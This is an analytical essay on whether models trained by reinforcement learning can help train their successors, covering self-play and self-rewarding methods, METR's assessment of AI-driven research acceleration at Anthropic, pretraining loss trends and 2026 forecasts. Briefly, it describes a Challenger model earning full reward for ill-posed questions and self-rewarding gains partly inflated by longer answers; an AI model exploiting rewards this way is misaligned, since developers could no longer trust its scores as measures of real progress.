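Training a model for a new profession takes thousands of tasks, graders and worked examples, and existing models can already write much of this material. The optimistic case assumes that a model trained by reinforcement learning supplies part of what its successor needs.

Whether this leads anywhere depends on how the gain from one round compares with the gain from the round before. Suppose that the first round adds 10 points on some open-ended scale, and each later round adds a fraction *r* of what the previous one added. All the rounds together then add

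10 / (1 − r)

points, however many there are. With *r* = 0.5 the total is 20 points, and with *r* = 0.9 it is 100. The gains continue without limit only if *r* stays at 1 or above. Most experiments cover two or three rounds, so they give only a rough idea of *r*.

### Solutions as training text

The simplest way for one model to help train another is to supply correct solutions. A trained model attempts problems with known answers, a program throws away the wrong attempts, and the developer trains another model on the rest. In an example from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained its older model V2.5 on solutions from an internal version of R1. This raised V2.5's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on a programming test. Its maths answers also became about twice as long.

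Solutions and explanations written by models can also be used in pretraining. The Qwen team had its Qwen2.5 models write trillions of the 36 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen3. It didn't publish a comparison with a Qwen3 pretrained without those tokens, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tested repeated rounds of training on Google's PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. In each round, the latest model wrote solutions, a checker kept the correct ones, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. On competition mathematics, the larger model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the process helped only a little. On programming problems, test scores fell in the second round while scores on the training problems kept rising. The team suspected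 overfitting, since it had only about a third as many programming problems as maths problems.

Without a checker, the results can be much worse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on text written by the previous model, and reported in *Nature* that the models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data. Keeping 10% of the original text in every round prevented most of the damage. Developers filter their models' output and mix it with human text, so the experiment doesn't predict what will happen to commercial models. But it does rule out the idea that a model can improve indefinitely just by training on its own text.

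### Tasks and graders

Models can also write training problems. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun et al., 2025) gave a model working code repositories without any human-written bug reports or tests. In one role, the model introduced bugs and wrote tests that exposed them, and in the other it tried to fix the bugs. Reinforcement learning on both roles raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained on human-written tasks.

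This is good evidence that a model can build useful environments for itself. But it still built them from software that people had written. The experiment was also a single training run, and it didn't test whether the improved model would build environments that taught a new base model more.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model write several answers to each request and score them. They then trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answers to its lowest-scoring ones. The starting model, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, won 9.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. It won 15.4% after one round of this training and 20.4% after two, so the second gain was nearly as large as the first (*r* is about 0.93).

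The model's judgments also improved slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with human rankings. But its answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds. GPT-4, which decided the comparisons, tends to pick longer answers, so some of the apparent progress in answer quality was probably due to length.

### Problems that a model sets itself

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by using no outside problems. A model writes short Python programs and turns them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. It then tries to solve them, and running the code gives the right answers. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average across programming and maths tests. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained only 3.2. Since Qwen2.5 models can gain a lot on maths tests even from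 random rewards, the Llama result may be the better guide to how much models learn from the puzzles themselves.

*R-Zero* (2025) uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. Nobody supplies the answers, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The two methods reward question-writing differently. If *p* is the Solver's success rate, or in *R-Zero* the share of its attempts that agree with the most common answer, the main part of the reward is

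1 − p in *Absolute Zero* (but 0 if no attempt succeeds), and 1 − 2|p − ½| in *R-Zero*.

| p | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in *R-Zero* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* favours questions that are barely solvable, and *R-Zero* favours those on which the Solver is split. After each round, the Challenger trains against the improved Solver, so the questions should get harder as the Solver gets better. The average scores on maths tests were:

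| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

The scores were still rising after three rounds, but the first round produced most of the gain (5.5 of 6.5 points for the smaller model and 4.2 of 5.5 for the larger). One would expect this if the method mostly draws out ability the base model already has.

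### Why rounds stall

One cause is wrong labels. *R-Zero* reports that the majority answers it used as labels were right 79% of the time in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against GPT-4o's answers. By then the Solver was being trained on wrong answers to more than a third of its questions. Taking more votes doesn't necessarily help. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over 9 attempts is right 27% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts only about 2%. *Absolute Zero* avoids this problem by running code to get the answers, which limits it to questions that code can answer.

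The variety of a model's solutions can shrink from one generation to the next even when every training solution is correct. Suppose 1% of a model's correct solutions use an unusual method, and the developer trains the next model on a random 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 uses that method is 0.99^100, or 37%. In that case the next model has no examples of the method to learn from, and may use it less in the solutions it produces for training its successor. Larger samples help, as does keeping solutions from earlier rounds.

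Questions can also drift in difficulty until they are too easy or too hard for the Solver to learn from with GRPO. Aiming for a 50% success rate should prevent this, but *R-Zero* estimates that rate only from how much the Solver's answers agree. A badly worded or unanswerable question can also split the answers evenly, which earns the Challenger the full reward.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram et al., 2026) uses a different reward. Its teacher model earns a reward when a student copy, after practising on the teacher's questions, gets better at a small set of real hard problems. The original model had failed each of these problems in all 128 attempts. The teacher wrote useful stepping stones to them, and this reward avoided the instability and loss of variety that came with rewards like *R-Zero*'s. Whether the questions were well posed mattered more than whether their answers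 were correct.

The result is encouraging for optimists, because a shortage of intermediate problems was one of the main reasons to expect reinforcement learning to get stuck. But somebody had to supply the hard problems and their answers, and the teacher would have had no goal without them.

### Models that do research on training

A model can also help its successor by improving the training method. It might write faster code, find a better algorithm or fix a bug. Any of these can raise the level at which a training run's performance plateaus, as the rounding fix in ScaleRL did.

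Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. So the gains on this task were still growing quickly from one generation to the next. Anthropic says a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. This is an unusually convenient research task, though, because anyone can measure the result by timing the code.

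Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took sessions in which a human researcher had gone wrong, showed Claude everything up to that point and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 22% for a model from 2024. The 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general, because the test only used moments when the researcher had made a mistake. The improvement between models is more informative.

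Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, still thinks the increase is informative. He argues that if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree.

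A common formula shows how an inference of this kind works. Let *s* be the share of a researcher's time that goes to coding, and suppose that other work can partly substitute for code. If code output rises 8-fold and the time spent on everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of

8^s

With *s* = 1/3 the factor is 2, and with *s* = 1/2 it is about 2.8. If useful code rises only 4-fold, half as much as total code, the factors fall to about 1.6 and 2. The result depends heavily on code quality, which line counts don't measure.

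John Schulman made the practical version of this point in his September conversation with Patel. He said that a model may write far more code than a person, but its weak spots still slow researchers down, so they don't become 100 times more productive. He gave this as the reason capabilities weren't yet growing explosively.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

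The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That is about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump rather than a faster trend.

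The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

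AI's share of this acceleration is even less certain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that's right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

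Staff report far larger effects on their own work. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These self-reports and the smaller estimate could both be roughly accurate if the work that sped up most wasn't what limited progress. People are also bad at estimating how long they would have taken without a tool they now use all day.

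So far, models mostly assist the researchers who train new ones. METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". It found no clear evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. METR isn't confident in its finding about bottlenecks, because its view changed several times as it received more detail.

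Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought they were the right decision. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

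METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on checkable tasks, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

A more basic limitation for the claim about reinforcement learning is that METR measured how much AI helps with research as a whole, not the effect of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers use Claude to write code, run experiments and analyse results for every stage of training. A better pretraining recipe would raise AECI just as a better set of environments would, and OpenAI's falling pretraining loss suggests that pretraining improvements have been large this year. Reinforcement learning presumably made Claude a much more useful research assistant,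 but if Claude's best contribution is to pretraining, then each generation strengthens the next through better base models rather than repeated rounds of RLVR.

METR saw separate measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, but the public version gives no acceleration figures for either. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. Separate growth rates for the two stages would be more useful here than another estimate of the overall rate.

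## What frontier models from 2024 to 2026 show

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released several years of pretraining loss figures for their base models. Developers don't publish separate growth rates for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but these figures let us roughly separate the two. The loss depends only on pretraining, so if two models have the same loss and one is far more capable, the difference must come from later training or from how long the model reasons before it answers.

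### Models with the same loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in November to support a proposal that developers agree on limits tied to pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. His main evidence is a comparison of well-known models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The losses and AECI scores below come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same scores for the OpenAI models. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

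| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 | 141.8 |

Epoch's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic adds many internal benchmarks to its version, so the two scales aren't directly comparable, according to the undated reference page *Epoch AI*. The two scores for each of these seven models differ by at most two points, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's internal benchmarks produced the pattern.

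OpenAI raised its models' scores from 127 to 149 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times more pretraining and little training to reason, scored 137, well below o1 and o3. Its lower loss was still a real improvement in prediction. A model with a loss of 0.904 gives the right next token a probability of about 40.5% (as a geometric average), while GPT-4.5, at 0.876, gives it about 41.6%. Over 1,000 tokens the difference compounds, so GPT-4.5 would give a typical passage of OpenAI's code a probability more than a trillion times as high as the other model would. Kaplan points out that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

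OpenAI didn't combine GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's reinforcement learning at the time. Epoch AI explains that post-training takes a lot of experiments, which cost more on a larger model, and that OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The nearest model to that combination, GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes from OpenAI's data points that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Its ECI is 158.7, 21 points higher than GPT-4.5's. He also notes that GPT-5.2 differs little from GPT-4 in loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 has an ECI of 153.3, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4.

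Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025 came from something other than lower pretraining loss. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the elicitation view, in which a forecaster can learn most of what matters about a model from its loss. But it fits the more careful version, since reinforcement learning could have drawn out abilities in those years that GPT-4's pretraining had already created.

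### What else changed with o1

Equal loss rules out better pretraining as the explanation for these gains, at least so far as the loss measures it, but it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of everything else done after pretraining. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained three points over its predecessor before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Developers also train on synthetic reasoning text between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Millidge thinks that stage produces most of the improvement. If a developer measures the loss before that stage, its benefits are counted together with those of reinforcement learning.

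Inference compute is the largest complication, because o1 writes a long chain of thought and GPT-4o doesn't. Two comparisons in Epoch's data suggest how much this matters. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, scored 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. Both had been through post-training, so the gap of about six points is a fair guess at how much long reasoning added. If it added as much to o1's score, it would explain less than half of o1's lead over GPT-4o.

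But one can't simply subtract those six points from the credit due to reinforcement learning, because a large part of what the training does is teach the model to use a long chain of thought well. The experiments on AIME showed this on a small scale, since extra sampling from a base model didn't get close to the trained model's accuracy. Separating the gains from training and from longer answers isn't necessary for judging what a given system can do, but it matters for judging whether further training will keep improving results, because longer answers cost money every time.

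Benchmarks may also overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On every measure except WeirdML, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

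Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers hadn't been training for. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. This is what we would expect if reinforcement learning helped most with the kinds of work models were trained on and only a little with much else. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change.

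### The fall in loss in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, when standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce the mathematical results that impressed Pachocki. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which would take five or six months to reach at the new rate and about three years at the old one.

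One explanation of the sudden change is fairly ordinary. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused room to add compute. If so, the steep line mostly reflects this backlog and should flatten once the backlog is gone. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

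Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, maintained throughout 2025 that pretraining had become boring but wasn't levelling off. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the new figures as confirmation. He is right that pretraining hadn't hit its limit, since GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876 in February 2025. But the models that most people used stayed near 0.90 for the rest of that year, so "plateau" accurately describes what OpenAI was releasing.

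Anthropic's figures also show falling loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models from August, September and November that appear on Kaplan's charts. The November model has a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher AECI score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. At both companies, pretraining and capability improved together.

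That supports the elicitation view only weakly, because nobody held reinforcement learning fixed. The 2026 models also have better base models, more environments, better harnesses and more inference compute than their predecessors. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms and not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He doesn't say whether those algorithms belong to pretraining or to reinforcement learning. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Mechanize's proposal to produce general skill by training on varied environments assumed about six times that for reinforcement learning alone, so Anthropic has made much of its progress without reinforcement learning on that scale.

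### How far to trust the loss figures

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it's possible, and says OpenAI admits it used only a little text for the test.

This could happen in at least two ways. First, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even if the model hasn't got worse. Suppose the new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.904 × 0.95, or about 0.859 per old token, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 would hide a real improvement. Measuring loss per byte of text would solve this problem, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman has suggested that developers do so. However, the change in tokens doesn't affect the comparison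 between GPT-4o and o1, and it can't easily explain a fall that began in 2026.

A change in training data could explain that fall. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and Pachocki warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which saw different data. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that pretraining teams work on. Raising this share would lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything else. Anthropic's curve also falls, which makes it less likely that the fall is purely an artefact of the training data. Publishing the loss on ordinary prose as well as code would help to settle the question.

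### The trend in capability scores

If reinforcement learning had kept adding as much as before, and better pretraining had added further gains, overall progress should have sped up in 2026. Up to August, the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) showed no sign of that. The best score among reasoning models rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

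The index may show no acceleration because reinforcement learning was running into diminishing returns just as pretraining recovered, so gains in one made up for the slowdown in the other. The index may also respond slowly to improvements in pretraining, or to anything its benchmarks don't cover. And the data stop in August, before GPT-6 and most of the autumn's mathematical results. Epoch's trend line, extended to early December, gives a score of about 169, with a 90% interval of 165 to 175 for the next model to take the lead. A score well above that would suggest that gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning add together.

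The comparison between 14 and 6 also has a weakness, because Epoch simplifies by counting every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including some that answer directly, such as GPT-4.1. The non-reasoning trend therefore stops in February 2025, with no control group after that. Extending it to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, compared with an actual best of 162.5, but nobody knows what developers would have achieved if they had put the same effort into pretraining alone. The reasoning trend also includes any gains from the better base models of 2026.

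Splitting the index by company somewhat clarifies the role of reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount, and the company has since caught up. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic covers this second speed-up, which many people attribute to coding agents. nostalgebraist suggests it could instead be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

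If that's right, scaling up reinforcement learning roughly doubles a developer's rate of progress once, not every year. The public data are sparse, and METR attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI's help with research, so both causes may contribute. But one doubling per company fits the straight lines that Epoch finds.

### Time horizons

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, avoids some of the problems of an index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds and GPT-5's was about three hours.

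Estimates differ on how much this growth sped up with reasoning models. Epoch AI estimated a 40% acceleration beginning in October 2024. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes an interpretation in which the doubling time halved from about 7 months to about 3.5. *Understanding AI* based its extrapolation on a doubling time of six or seven months, close to the old rate.

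These rates imply quite different horizons by the spring of 2026. A horizon of three hours in August 2025 would grow in eight and a half months to about 7 hours if it doubled every 7 months, about 10 hours if the rate were 40% faster, and about 16 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. foxphilip gives 12 or 16 hours as plausible values for the best model at the time of writing, so a forecast made in 2025 using the old rate would have been much too low.

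The estimates are so loose because the tasks are running out. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the time horizon and β the steepness of the decline. Suppose β = 0.6 and most of the available tasks take about 4 hours. A model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 66% of them and one with a 16-hour horizon 70%. With 50 such tasks, chance alone moves the result by about 7 points either way, so the test can't tell the two models apart. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

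METR's latest update, from 20 November, covers how well the public models can help with AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these abilities are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The choice of tasks matters as much as the margin of error for the argument about reinforcement learning. Developers train most on long programming jobs with a clear test of success, so a rising time horizon is strong evidence about that kind of work and much weaker evidence about other kinds.

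### The mathematics of 2026

The year's most famous result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it in November. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. Pachocki describes solutions to open questions arriving one after another in a single Slack thread at OpenAI.

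These results refute some familiar objections. One is LeCun's claim that language models only retrieve solutions. Another is that small errors compound, so a long argument by a language model must go wrong somewhere. A model that got each line right 99.99% of the time and never revised its work would indeed write 76,000 lines without a mistake only about once in 2,000 attempts. But models can use a proof checker to find their errors, and can keep repairing them for as long as they have compute. The results also strongly support the optimists' premise that a checker and enough compute produce expert skill.

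They are less helpful for judging whether reinforcement learning created the ability. Pachocki credits the lower loss, and the timing fits. But Microsoft says its own base model, which has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, is in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's. So Sol had already solved a famous open problem with a loss of roughly 0.82, and nothing special seems to happen at 0.76. More likely, the number of problems within reach grew steadily, and a great many came within reach at about the same time. Mowshowitz raises a related doubt, that loss and mathematical skill may move together simply because everything is improving.

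Calling such a proof latent in the base model also means little. A base model that got each line right 99% of the time would produce those 76,000 lines about once in 10³³² attempts. Pretraining supplied knowledge and single steps, but something else had to provide the planning, checking and persistence. Reinforcement learning is the most likely source of much of that, though no company has compared its base model with the trained one on open problems, giving both the same tools and compute.

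Mathematics is also one of the most favourable fields for this kind of training, because the question is fixed in advance, a failed attempt wastes only compute, and Lean rejects wrong proofs. Work on the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't contradict sceptics who predicted in 2025 that models would do well wherever a checker exists and struggle elsewhere.

### Forecasts that the gains would slow

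*How far can reasoning models scale?*, a May 2025 article by Josh You of Epoch AI, contains the best-known forecast of a slowdown. According to the article, if developers kept multiplying their compute for reasoning training by ten every few months, as OpenAI had between o1 and o3, it would catch up with their total training compute, perhaps within a year. Reasoning compute could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. Ord similarly forecast in late 2025 that there would be another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before gains became expensive.

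On compute, You was probably right, and if anything too cautious. By xAI's account, Grok 4 reached roughly equal shares in July 2025, two months later. The slowdown in overall capability hadn't come by the summer of 2026, since Epoch's line was still straight in June. No model beat Claude Fable 5's June score in the following two months, but a pause that long is well within normal variation.

Both forecasts did better on the narrower question of what reinforcement learning does for a base model that stays much the same. OpenAI's own models are the place to look, because their loss barely changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. The scores here are Epoch's, and the yearly rates follow from the release dates:

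| Step | Pretraining loss | Gain in ECI | Time | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | unchanged | 13.9 | 7 months | 23 |
| o1 to o3 | almost unchanged | 4.4 | 4 months | 13 |
| o3 to GPT-5.2 | little changed | 6.3 | 8 months | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol | fell to about 0.82 | 7.8 | 7 months | 13 |

The gains slowed while the loss stayed flat and picked up a little when the loss fell. Ord's argument and the elicitation view both predict this pattern, but it is limited evidence. Each score has a margin of error of about two points or more, so the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The first gain also includes the one-off benefit of letting the model reason at length. Even the slowest rate, 10 points a year, is faster than the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models.

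So the forecasters were right that reinforcement learning could be scaled cheaply only for a short time, but wrong if they expected AI progress as a whole to slow when that ended. They missed the recovery of pretraining. Epoch AI had seen that possibility in 2025, when it predicted that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, but the fall in loss suggests the prediction was right.

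### Forecasts of AGI

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than Hassabis's definition, so the two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest.

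An outside panel gave far later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting world events) said 2047.

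Part of the two-decade gap comes from the wording of the question. "Every occupation" includes the work that is hardest to check and practise, and one profession that is hard to automate is enough to delay the date. The panel also answered in April and May, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and most of the fall in OpenAI's loss. Hassabis and Legg have seen unreleased models, but they also work for a company that sells AI. None of these forecasts is specifically about reinforcement learning. If Hassabis turned out to be right because of better pretraining or a method that nobody has published yet, the claim that scaling reinforcement learning leads to AGI would still be false.
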